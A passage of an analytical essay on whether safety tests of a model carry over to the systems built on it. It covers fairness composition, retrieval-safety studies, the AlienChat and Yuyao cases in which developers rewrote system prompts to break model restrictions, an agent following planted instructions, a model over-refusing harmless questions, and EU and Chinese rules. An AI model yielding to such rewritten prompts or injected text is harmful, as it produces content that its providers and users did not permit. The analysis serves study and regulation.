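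The objection is much weaker for harms that nobody intends, such as an invented refund policy. An honest builder who downloads the weights can add one of the open-source filters that *A Different Approach to AI Safety* compares. The developer then has to tell the builder which safeguards the download lacks.

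## Can a system break a rule when its models pass?

The transfer claim fails because safeguards can make a system comply even when its model would not on its own. The sufficiency claim fails if a model that passes its test can end up in a system that breaks the rule. The error-rate formula allows for this, since a builder can combine a good model with a faulty component, such as an outdated safety notice. That fault is fairly easy to catch by testing the notice. Violations are harder to catch when every component would pass a test of its own.

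### Fair classifiers in an unfair system

The clearest examples come from mathematics. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies what happens when a builder combines several classifiers, which are programs that sort people into categories such as "show this advertisement" and "don't". The paper mostly uses a definition called individual fairness, which Dwork and others proposed in 2011. It requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision have similar chances of each outcome.

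For a yes/no decision, let *p*(*u*) be the probability that the classifier says yes to person *u*. Let *D*(*u*, *v*) be a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how different *u* and *v* are for this decision. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

|*p*(*u*) − *p*(*v*)| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

If two people are equally qualified for a job, *D* is 0 and their chances must be identical. Choosing *D* is difficult, and one attraction of definitions that compare whole groups is that they don't need *D*.

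Suppose an employer and a grocery delivery service can each bid for the only advertising space on a website. Ann and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so *D* is 0 for the employer. Ann is much more likely to order groceries, so *D* is 0.6 for the delivery service. Each advertiser decides at random whether to bid, with the probabilities below, and the delivery service wins if both bid.

| | Ann | Ben | Difference | Allowed difference |
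|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer bids | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery service bids | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Job advertisement appears | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |

Both advertisers are fair. But Ann sees the job advertisement only if the delivery service doesn't bid (probability 0.2) and the employer does (0.5), so her chance is 0.1. Ben's chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so he is four times as likely to see it, although they are equally qualified for the job.

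Dwork and Ilvento proved that changing the rule for ties does not remove the problem in general. For any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, and any way of breaking ties, some pair of individually fair classifiers produces an unfair combination. Not every pair does. If the delivery service had bid equally often on Ann and Ben, nothing would have gone wrong. But Dwork and Ilvento think the problem is common in practice, and they point to research on real advertising in which gender-neutral campaigns reached men and women unevenly because some groups' attention cost more.

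More tests of the employer's classifier would not have revealed the problem, because it treats Ann and Ben identically every time. The employer may not be able to collect the relevant data. In one of the paper's examples, an employer checks its hiring for equal treatment by race and gender, while other systems legitimately treat parents differently from everyone else. Parents of a particular race and gender may then lose out, but the law may forbid the employer to ask who is a parent.

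Changing the website fixes the problem with the advertisements. The website can first toss a coin to choose an advertiser and then let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. Ann and Ben then each see the job advertisement with probability 0.25, although neither classifier has changed. However, the space stays empty more often. Ann sees some advertisement 65% of the time instead of 90%, and Ben 35% instead of 60%.

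A system can also break the rule when people aren't competing for a single space. Suppose two students' records justify a difference of at most 0.1 in their chances of admission, and each of five colleges admits one student with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.2. Each college is fair, but if what matters is getting into at least one and the colleges decide independently, the first student's chance is 83% and the second's is 67%, a gap of 16 points. Order can matter too. If a company interviews two identical candidates in turn, accepts each with probability 0.5 and stops once it has accepted someone, the second candidate gets the job only a quarter of the time.

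Dwork and Ilvento also showed the converse, that a builder can combine seemingly unfair components into a fair system. For example, suppose one automated screener passes Ann with probability 0.7 and Ben with 0.3, and another does the reverse. If the software assigns each applicant to a screener by coin toss, both have a 0.5 chance of passing and the system meets the definition, even though an applicant assigned to the less favorable screener then has only a 0.3 chance. Dwork and Ilvento therefore warn against drawing "either positive or negative conclusions" about a system's fairness from tests of its components alone.

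### Adding documents to a safety-trained model

These results concern a property that depends on comparing people. Harmful answers might be different, if a language model that behaves well on its own also behaves well in any system built around it. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which the shop's chatbot uses to get its return policies, is a good test of this because it is common and looks harmless.

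*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked highest and an instruction to use only those. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe. Two models also judged the paragraphs, and a set counted as unsafe if at least one paragraph in it was. By that measure, 94.7% of the sets were safe.

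Eight of the 11 models gave unsafe answers much more often with documents than without them. The rate for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 risk categories without documents and in all 16 with them.

| Model | Unsafe answers without documents | With safe documents | With at least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
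| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The first three rows count against the sufficiency claim. These models look equally safe in the first column, but when only harmless paragraphs were added, two of them gave unsafe answers more than ten times as often as the third.

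The last column needs more caution because its questions differ from those in the other columns. Most of the unsafe paragraphs were about malware, so most of the column's questions are too. The experiment changed both the instructions and the documents, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from each. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

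An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers to find out how safe documents could lead to them. Sometimes the model misused harmless information, as when it turned a paragraph on why people deny climate change and how to respond into a misleading speech in favour of denial. In other cases it added harmful material from its training that it had withheld when answering without documents. The researchers suspect that safety training has less effect when a model summarises sources because the training mostly covers answering people directly, but they did not test this.

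They did test whether models obey the instruction to use only the documents. They asked 445 harmless questions and supplied random, irrelevant paragraphs, so a model that obeyed should have got every answer wrong. Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium got 28.8% right, GPT-4o got 2.9% and Llama-3-8B got 0.3%. A builder who relies on the prompt "answer only from these documents" as a safeguard may therefore be mistaken.

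Google's Gemma-7B seemed to become slightly safer when given documents, but this was because it was poor at finding information and the judge counted its failures as safe behaviour. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even when given paragraphs containing the answers, while every other model refused less than 5%.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tried to separate these causes in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a University of Ottawa study. They built harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and used 346 of them to test five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered under four conditions: with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. The researchers chose the documents themselves, so a bad search program could not make a model look safe. An answer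 counted as unsafe if two of three AI judges flagged it.

All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents included the answer to the harmful question. The share of harmful questions answered correctly also rose, from 6.4% to 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 15.9% to 82.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These figures overstate the danger, since the answers come from a public encyclopedia, some describe historical events, and the judges flagged fewer answers as unsafe than were correct. But a test without documents would have missed most of this behaviour.

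The study only partly confirmed the more surprising result, that harmless documents can make a model unsafe. When the documents were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer, three models fell back to about their original rate of unsafe answers or lower. Phi-4 stayed slightly above its original rate, at a very low level. Only Qwen remained clearly less safe than it had been without documents. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given related ones, it noted that they lacked the answer and then listed steps anyway. Every model gave its safest answers with random documents, which counts against the idea that a longer input is enough to weaken safety training.

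Some of the safety with random documents was again accidental. A model that replies "the documents don't mention this" hasn't refused to help, and its reply may change once somebody adds a document that does. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that evaluators should count unwillingness and lack of information separately. A model tested alone may also pass because it doesn't know the answer, then fail once the system supplies it.

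Both studies give some support to a weaker version of the sufficiency claim, that a model's good score is evidence, but not proof, that the system will follow the rule. An and colleagues concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it, and their ranking of the models stayed mostly the same, with Gemma as the main exception. In the Ottawa study, Phi-4 was safest and Llama second, both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third safest to least safe when documents were added. A score for the model alone therefore helps somewhat in choosing between models, but is of little use for predicting how often a product will break a rule.

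Neither study shows how large the effect is for today's strongest models. The first tested models from 2023 and 2024, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the study's questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. They also did not test filters or document curation, both of which they recommend for real products.

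### From answers to actions

A chatbot with retrieval only produces text, whereas an agent can search, send messages or change files, and take many steps before anyone checks its work. Several groups have examined whether safety declines in agents that can search. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who claimed that the decline is "largely independent of retrieved context itself", and Zhan and colleagues (2026), who studied the trade-off between safety and usefulness in search agents. The claim by Yu and colleagues seems to conflict with the Ottawa finding that the content of the documents matters a lot. Both could be true, since turning a model into an agent changes its instructions and the number of steps it takes, as well as what it reads.

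To isolate the effect of tools, a tester would have to give one model the same requests with and without them. The legal scenarios from Aithos don't isolate it, because every model in them had tools and instructions that pushed it towards breaking the law. The experiments on CaMeL come closer in one respect. Without CaMeL's protection, GPT-4.1 often followed an attacker's planted instructions. An ordinary chat test could not have produced this failure, because a chat between one user and one model contains no text from an outsider.

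El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that testers should evaluate an agent as a system, over whole sequences of decisions. For a model, they write, the usual question is whether an output is correct. For an agent, it is whether the system behaved correctly over time and within its constraints. They offer arguments and no experiment, but simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a model breaks a rule in one reply out of 1,000, and a tester considers this acceptable. If an agent built on the model takes 200 steps to finish a job, and each step carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one violation is

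1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

To keep the risk for the whole job below 1%, the model would need a failure rate of about one in 20,000 steps. Real failures probably cluster in difficult jobs, which would lower the share of jobs affected, but the test on single replies doesn't measure this clustering either.

El Filali and Bedar also warn against blaming the model whenever an agent fails. The task may have been ambiguous, or the software around the model may have been broken. For instance, if a test task leaves out a file path that the grader expects, the score partly measures guesswork. A failed test of the system or of the model alone doesn't show that the other would fail.

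### The AlienChat convictions

Researchers who build a system in the laboratory know what they changed, but a Shanghai court had to work this out afterwards in the case of AlienChat, a companion chatbot. In September 2025 the court convicted the app's two developers of producing obscene material for profit. They had launched it in 2023 on top of a foreign company's language model. Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reports that they had connected the model without the security assessment or registration that China requires.

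By the time users' complaints led to the developers' arrest in April 2024, the app had about 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had spent a total of 3.63 million yuan on memberships. Police experts examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users, chosen at random, and classified 3,618 of them (29%) as obscene. The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users.

etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026), a report from a Hong Kong financial news service, gives the fullest account of the defence. It reports that one disputed question was whether a provider could escape liability by blaming a flaw in the model if nobody had intended the sexual content. The lawyers argued that the main developer never meant to build a sex-chat tool and had changed the system prompt to make the characters livelier and more human because users wanted emotional company. They also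 argued that the developers had neither produced nor spread the chats, because these arose privately between each user and the AI.

The district court rejected this. It found that the developers had written and rewritten the system prompt to overcome the model's moral restrictions, which let the model keep producing obscene text. In the court's view, they had designed and "optimised" the app for this purpose, its output was highly controllable and predictable, and they had real control over it. The court also considered features outside the model, such as the app's ranking of popular characters and its rewards for the users who created them. According to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026), the rewards encouraged long and repeated conversations, and some customers complained that the chatbot often steered them towards explicit scenes.

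Both developers appealed. The appeal court adjourned the first hearing in January 2026 to consider whether experts should explain the technology, and held a second in May. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the court left the sentences at four years and 18 months but changed the offence to "making and disseminating" obscene material for profit. According to IT之家's *国内首起 AI 开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, the prosecutors had charged the main developer only with dissemination, while the district court convicted him only of making the material, having accepted that private chats don't circulate in the usual way. The appeal court's wording suggests that it took a broader view of dissemination, and its judgment is final.

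In a similar case in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, a court sentenced six people in 2026 to between 37 and 46 months in prison, and none of them appealed. Global Times' *Six jailed in China for using AI 'jailbreak' restrictions* describes how the group rewrote a model's system prompt and sold more than 370,000 sexual chats and images for about $24,000. The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built. In *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报, *Legal Daily*, 2026), one of the judges said that generative models usually have built-in filters and are not in themselves tools of crime, but that the defendants had turned a general tool into one that specialised in obscene content.

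Both courts therefore assumed that the developer had supplied the model with restrictions and that the app's builders had removed them. This fits the pattern of a passing model in a failing system, but the evidence is weaker than in the experiments. The police figures for AlienChat describe the finished app, so they don't separate the effect of the prompt from the model's own tendencies. An experiment could separate them by sending the same users' messages to the same model with and without the developers' prompt and comparing the share of obscene replies. A criminal court also only has to decide whether the defendants were responsible, and they could be responsible even if the model had written some obscene replies without their help.

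A model whose restrictions give way to a new system prompt arguably should not have passed. If the test included hostile prompts and retrieved documents, the model would fail it, and AlienChat and the retrieval experiments would no longer be counterexamples. This is a good reason to make tests of models stricter, and An and colleagues recommend safety training that covers retrieval. But to defend the sufficiency claim this way, the model would have to behave well under every prompt and document that any builder might add. Nobody can test that, and it is far more than most guidelines ask of any one product. Ann's case would also remain a counterexample, because she loses out even though both classifiers pass any test of individual fairness.

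### What changes between the test and the product

The ways a system can go wrong around a passing model are easier to see in a formula. Suppose a user sends message *x*, the system adds context *c* (its instructions and any retrieved text), and the model replies *y*. The system's rate of violations is the sum, over all combinations of *x*, *c* and *y*, of

*Q*(*x*) × *R*(*c* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *c*) × *H*(*x*, *c*, *y*).

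*Q* is how often users send each message, *R* is how often the system adds each context, and π is the model's probability of giving each reply. *H* is 1 if the system breaks the rule after the model gives that reply, and 0 otherwise. Only π is a property of the model. Anyone testing the model alone has to choose *Q*, *R* and *H*, and the score holds for that choice.

New inputs change *R*. Retrieved documents, for example, can keep changing it after launch. A product that searches the news draws on a different set of articles every day, so a test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model or the software.

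Changed instructions also act through *R*. The AlienChat developers wrote theirs on purpose, but a builder can cause failures by accident. Models are trained on a particular format, with markers that separate the instructions from the user's message, and El Filali and Bedar note that some fail dramatically when a tester uses another format. Such failures are a good reason for the MLCommons rule that a graded system with a new system prompt counts as untested.

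Giving a system new ways to act changes *H*, even if the model's replies stay the same. A command to delete a customer's records does nothing in a chat window, but it takes effect in a system that can run it. The command might not affect the model's score for harmful text, since customers often want their records deleted.

Interaction between components also works through *H*, because whether a reply leads to a violation depends on what the other components do with it. This mechanism explains the job advertisements, and it is what Leveson means when she calls safety emergent. Better tests of the model help least here, because violations can occur even when π is flawless.

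*Q* changes with the population of users. Suppose a model gives a forbidden reply to 5% of hostile messages and to 0.01% of ordinary ones. If 1% of the messages in a test are hostile, the model fails on about 0.06% of them all. In a product where 20% are hostile, the same model fails on about 1%, or 17 times as often. Builders influence the share of hostile messages. AlienChat's rankings and rewards favoured characters that kept people talking, and the app probably attracted users who wanted what those characters offered.

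Users can also change *H*, because the same answer may be acceptable for one person and harmful for another. Indira Saravanan and Fraser give the example of dangerous information given to a trained intelligence officer, a layperson or a schoolchild. An and colleagues counted legal questions as a risk in their test because the model might be practising law without a licence, but they similarly note that answering such questions may not be a violation in a product built on a collection of statutes.

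## Do laws turn duties on systems into duties on models?

The EU's AI Act places a short list of duties directly on the providers of general-purpose models. Most of the Act's other rules bind the companies that provide or use systems, and the European Commission has had to explain how much of the work of complying those companies may leave to the model's provider. China and the United States divide duties between models and systems differently.

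### Two lists of duties in the AI Act

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep documentation and logs, give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must show in a conformity assessment that it has done all this before selling the system.

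The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, inform downstream providers about its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Some models count as posing a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

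Neither list contains the other. The Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems but not for models, so it does not fit the transfer claim. It also does not fit the subset claim, because it requires a published summary of training content for models but not for high-risk systems. Documentation and security appear on both lists, but the documents are meant for different readers.

The AI Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, changed several dates. The European Union explains in the recitals that it postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place.

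| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the practices on the Act's original list of prohibitions | Providers and deployers of systems | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation, copyright and systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Providers of systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking generated content | Providers of systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
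| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring | Mainly providers of systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Mainly providers of systems | 2 August 2028 |

The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay does not cover the transparency duties, which already apply to high-risk systems too. A bank that scores loan applicants with a language model therefore has until December 2027 to meet its main duties, while the model's provider has had to give the bank documentation since 2025. High-risk systems already on the market when their date arrives can stay there as they are until their provider significantly changes the design. The recital on this point refers to the "type and model" of an AI system, where "model" means a version of a product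 rather than an AI model.

One of the high-risk duties, in Article 10, requires providers of high-risk systems that involve trained models to develop them from training, validation and test data that meet certain quality criteria. This is clear enough for a bank that trains its own credit model. If the bank builds on a general-purpose language model, it is less clear whether the criteria cover the enormous collection of text the developer trained it on. On a broad reading, they do, and the bank has to vouch for data it has never seen. Guldimann and colleagues seem to have assumed something like this reading when they argued that nobody could lawfully build a high-risk system on the models they examined. On a narrow reading, the criteria cover only the data the bank itself uses. That would be workable, but it would leave out what is probably the largest source of bias in the product.

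The Act deals with this dependence mostly through contracts. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the provider can comply fully. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, but this exception doesn't cover general-purpose models. A developer who lets anybody download its weights seems unlikely to sign an agreement with every bank that downloads them.

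The Omnibus also specified what the original provider must do when another company turns its system into a high-risk one. The provider must supply documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be changed in this way. The arguments about downstream builders' lack of knowledge support duties like these, to inform and to help. Nothing in Article 25 requires the supplied model to meet the high-risk requirements by itself.

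Supervision is divided the same way. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models. It also supervises systems whose provider made the underlying model or belongs to the same corporate group, with some exceptions. Because one company built the shop's chatbot and another made the model, a national authority would normally supervise the chatbot and the AI Office would supervise the model.

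### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The duties in Article 50 come closest to things a model does. Its first paragraph requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. In the shop's case, this duty falls on the software firm, not on the shop or the company that trained the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them.

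The software firm may choose how to tell users that they are dealing with AI. It can use a line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" near the input box, a greeting in the chatbot's first message, or a spoken statement at the start of a telephone call. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is the word "assistant" or a remark that the product "uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually sufficient. The Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary where the risk of misleading people is higher, such as in health advice, AI companions and complaint handling, the last of which could easily apply to a shop.

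The duty described so far requires nothing of the model, but the Commission adds that providers must ensure disclosure whenever someone asks the system what it is, or when the exchange suggests that the person is probably confused about this. A chatbot that displays the right notice but then claims to be human would fail this test. COMPL-AI's yes/no questions about being human are therefore more relevant to the duty than they would be if a notice were always enough.

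The firm could still meet the condition without a cooperative model, by using software that recognises the question "Are you a robot?" and displays a stored answer. Recognising confusion is harder, because a confused customer may never ask directly. She might thank the chatbot for staying late at work. In most products the cheapest way to notice this will be to use the language model that is already reading the message, so the model will need to be able to recognise confusion. This derived requirement comes from the firm's design, and another firm could use a separate classifier instead.

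The Commission's approach to AI agents relies more on the model. An agent that makes bookings or negotiates purchases may write to people who have never seen its user interface. The Commission expects agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it should design the agent "at the architecture level", and instruct it, to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. An instruction works only if the model follows it. For email, though, software can put a label at the top of each message, which is one of the Commission's examples.

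Whether the duty applies depends on the product. It does not apply if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission accepts that this is obvious for a coding assistant available only to professional developers and for an internal assistant used by trained staff who know what it is, but not for helpdesk chatbots. The same language model can be inside all three products, and only the helpdesk's provider would have to notify its users. The duty also does not cover systems that only exchange data with other machines. A rule that applied to the model would have to ignore these differences or require the model to identify which product it was in.

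### Marking generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. The Commission does not accept a mark that only the company can check, so providers must also give people who come across the content a way to check whether it is AI-generated, with results that humans can read.

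The scope of this duty also depends on what the system does with the model's output. The duty does not cover source code, very short outputs such as single words and image captions, messages that only machines will process, or an agent's intermediate reasoning. It also does not cover standard editing, such as correcting a text without changing its meaning. Certain technical output that stays within a company is exempt if the company has safeguards to keep it there. A developer whose model marks everything therefore does more than the law requires of many products built on the model.

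The Commission accepts that a provider can mark content after the system generates it, mark it during generation, or rely on the underlying model to mark it. Possible techniques include watermarks, metadata (information attached to a file), fingerprints and logs. A system can therefore comply even if its model has no watermark. The software firm could, for example, log its chatbot's replies and offer a page where anyone can check whether a given text is among them, as long as this works well enough in practice. This reading conflicts with Guldimann and colleagues' conclusion that all 12 models failed the Act because none had a built-in watermark.

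### How far the duty moved towards model providers

The EU came closest to putting the marking duty on models while experts were drafting a code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show how they comply. The Commission published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Is it all becoming clear*, signatories to the draft code that also provided generative models were expected to have machine-readable marking in place for the models' output before putting the models on the market. Signatories with open-weight models were to encode the marks in the weights during training. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes the same expectation of marking before release.

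This was a requirement on the model itself, since someone could test the model for it before any product existed. It made sense because someone who downloads a model can switch off a watermark that the surrounding software adds. A mark in the weights is copied along with them, though further training might weaken it. But the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) addressed its marking section to providers of generative AI *systems*, so the expectation applied only to companies that signed as system providers and also made models. A company that offered only a model had no duty under Article 50 that the code could help it meet.

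Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) dates the final Code to 10 June 2026. The European Commission's answers to questions about the final text, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, again describe the marking section as one for system providers. The Commission adds that the Code creates no obligations beyond the Act and distinguishes legally necessary measures from purely voluntary ones. Anything the Code asks of a company purely as a model provider can therefore only be voluntary. A second set of Commission answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, states that the Code targets duties "at the system level". The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have both assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show compliance.

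The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 took a similar course. The Commission consulted on a draft in May 2026. The European Commission (2026) approved the content on 20 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply, but delayed formal adoption until the translations were ready. Its website, last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

The guidelines have a short passage on general-purpose models, which makes four points:

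- Article 50 "does not explicitly apply to GPAI models", where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.
- If one company provides both the model and the system built on it, it *could* carry out the transparency measures in the model.
- Providers of other general-purpose and generative models fall outside Article 50, but the Commission encourages them to add appropriate measures to the model, both to help identify interactive AI systems and to mark content. It gives as its main reason that this makes compliance easier for downstream providers.
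- For models with systemic risk, such measures may, where appropriate, be part of what the provider does to reduce that risk under Article 55.

The third point rules out the implied duty that the word "explicitly" in the first point might suggest, because the Commission writes there that these providers are outside the article's scope. Only the fourth point has any legal force. If mass deception by a very capable model counted as a systemic risk, the model's provider would have to reduce that risk, and marking could be one way to do so. That duty would come from Article 55, which is about models, rather than from Article 50.

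Open-source developers are in the same position. They have to comply with Article 50 if they publish a complete chatbot, but not if they publish only a model, data or tools. The Commission still encourages them to design these components with transparency in mind where that is proportionate and feasible.

### Relying on somebody else's mark

The software firm may use a mark added by the model's provider or another company, to the extent that the mark meets the Act's standard. A mark in the model can therefore be enough for the system, but the firm remains responsible for demonstrating compliance. The Commission applies the same principle to detection, so a firm that depends on another company's detector must make sure that the detector complies and displays its results properly.

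Simple arithmetic shows why the proof matters. Marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable as far as this is technically feasible, and the Commission defines reliability by the variety of content that the provider's own system generates. Suppose a text watermark works by favouring a secret half of the vocabulary, a different half for each word, so that 70% of the words in a marked text come from the favoured halves. In unmarked text the share would be about 50%. A marked text of *n* words then has about 0.2*n* more favoured words than one would expect by chance. In unmarked text the number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5√*n*, so a typical marked text stands out by

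0.2*n* / 0.5√*n* = 0.4√*n* standard deviations.

In a 400-word essay, the excess of favoured words is 8 standard deviations, which is practically impossible to reach by accident. In a 25-word reply about returning a pair of shoes it is only 2, and about one unmarked text in 44 would look at least as suspicious. The model's provider could honestly report that its watermark works after testing it on essays, even if the same watermark is too weak for the short replies of the shop's chatbot. The shop's software could also remove the mark by sending each reply through a separate translation program, which would replace the favoured words.

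A watermark of this kind has to be added while the model is generating the text, so only whoever runs the model can add it. If the software firm uses the model through the provider's servers, it can only log the text or mark it in some other way after receiving it. The Commission does not require technically unfeasible solutions, and it considers feasibility within the architecture concerned. But it also calls feasibility an objective matter that does not depend on the resources and capabilities of individual providers. It is therefore uncertain whether a firm could be excused because its supplier offers no watermark.

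A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if the company is small or medium-sized. Firms that face such fines have a reason to prefer models that already mark their output, so commercial pressure may achieve some of what the draft Code attempted. The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so there has been little time to see whether this has happened.

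### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans the marketing or use of AI *systems* for certain practices, including social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work. The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines affect makers of general-purpose products more than one might expect from the article alone.

Harm often comes from how somebody uses a system, but the Commission holds that providers are responsible too. It says they should not release a system, including a general-purpose one, that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or to be used directly for a prohibited practice. It expects them to take effective and verifiable measures against foreseeable misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate, to exclude prohibited uses in their terms, and to tell deployers what human oversight is necessary.

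For a general chatbot, which may consist of little besides the model, this comes close to a requirement on the model. Aithos's scenario, in which a team leader asks for an overview of her staff's engagement, is an example of misuse that a provider could foresee. The provider could guard against it by training the model to refuse or by using a filter, and the guidelines do not require either in particular. They also do not require safeguards that no user can ever get round.

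The Omnibus wrote a similar test into the Act for its new bans on sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The test covers the provider's safeguards and whether a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable result. The list includes properties of both the model and the product, and the provider can respond to a problem in one by changing the other. The European Union also states in a recital that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A model that could produce forbidden images is therefore lawful inside a system that reliably prevents them.

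The wording also matters for open models, because a system breaks the ban only if people can get the images from it "without requiring significant technical modification". A user who retrains a downloaded model to remove its safeguards has presumably made such a modification, so the original provider would not be responsible for the result under this test. The provider could be responsible if a cleverly worded prompt were enough to get the images. When people find ways around the safeguards, the provider has to correct the problem as far as is reasonable given how it released the system, and a recital mentions open-source releases as a case in which this matters.

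### Duties on models that a filter can help to meet

In the opposite case, a company meets a duty on its model by changing something outside the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which is separate from the marking Code, provides an example. Providers of models with systemic risk can sign its safety and security chapter to show how they comply with Article 55. Measure 5.1 commits them to appropriate safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, taking into account how they release the model.

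Some of the measure's examples change the model itself, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. Others leave the weights unchanged, such as monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, giving access only to vetted customers, widening access in stages, withholding the weights at first, and giving other companies tools to reduce the risks.

So although this duty concerns a model, testing the weights alone cannot show whether a company has met it. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share a model but differ in their filters, which are the kind of measure that counts under the Code. A tester who found that the bare model helped with dangerous biology would have learned something useful about the model, but would not know whether Anthropic had met its duty.

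Under this measure, a provider's options also depend on how it releases the model. A provider that keeps the model on its own servers can choose from the whole list, but one that publishes the weights can hardly rely on filters or vetting, so it has to build more safeguards into the model or delay the release. The same duty therefore requires different things of two models with identical abilities. A provider's compliance may also protect downstream builders less than it appears to. For instance, the provider may have agreed to switch off the filters for a particular customer.

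### China's rules reach the model by name

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven government agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Like the EU's Article 50, they are therefore framed around services, and they don't cover a laboratory that trains a model without offering it to the public. But they define generative AI technology as models and related techniques that can generate content, and they count a company as a provider even if it only offers access through a programming interface.

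The duties cover much of how the model is made. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data, build and optimise models, and deliver the service. They must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. If a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and then report to the authorities. The Chinese measures thus name further training as one possible remedy, whereas the EU's rules on marking leave the provider free to fix a problem anywhere in the system.

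A technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024 to help companies pass the required security assessment, goes further. A company that builds its service on somebody else's foundation model should use one that its developer has registered with the authorities. AlienChat's developers, who connected their app to a foreign model, did not do this. The document also sets pass marks for two tests, each with at least 300 questions that the company draws from separate collections. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the legitimate ones.

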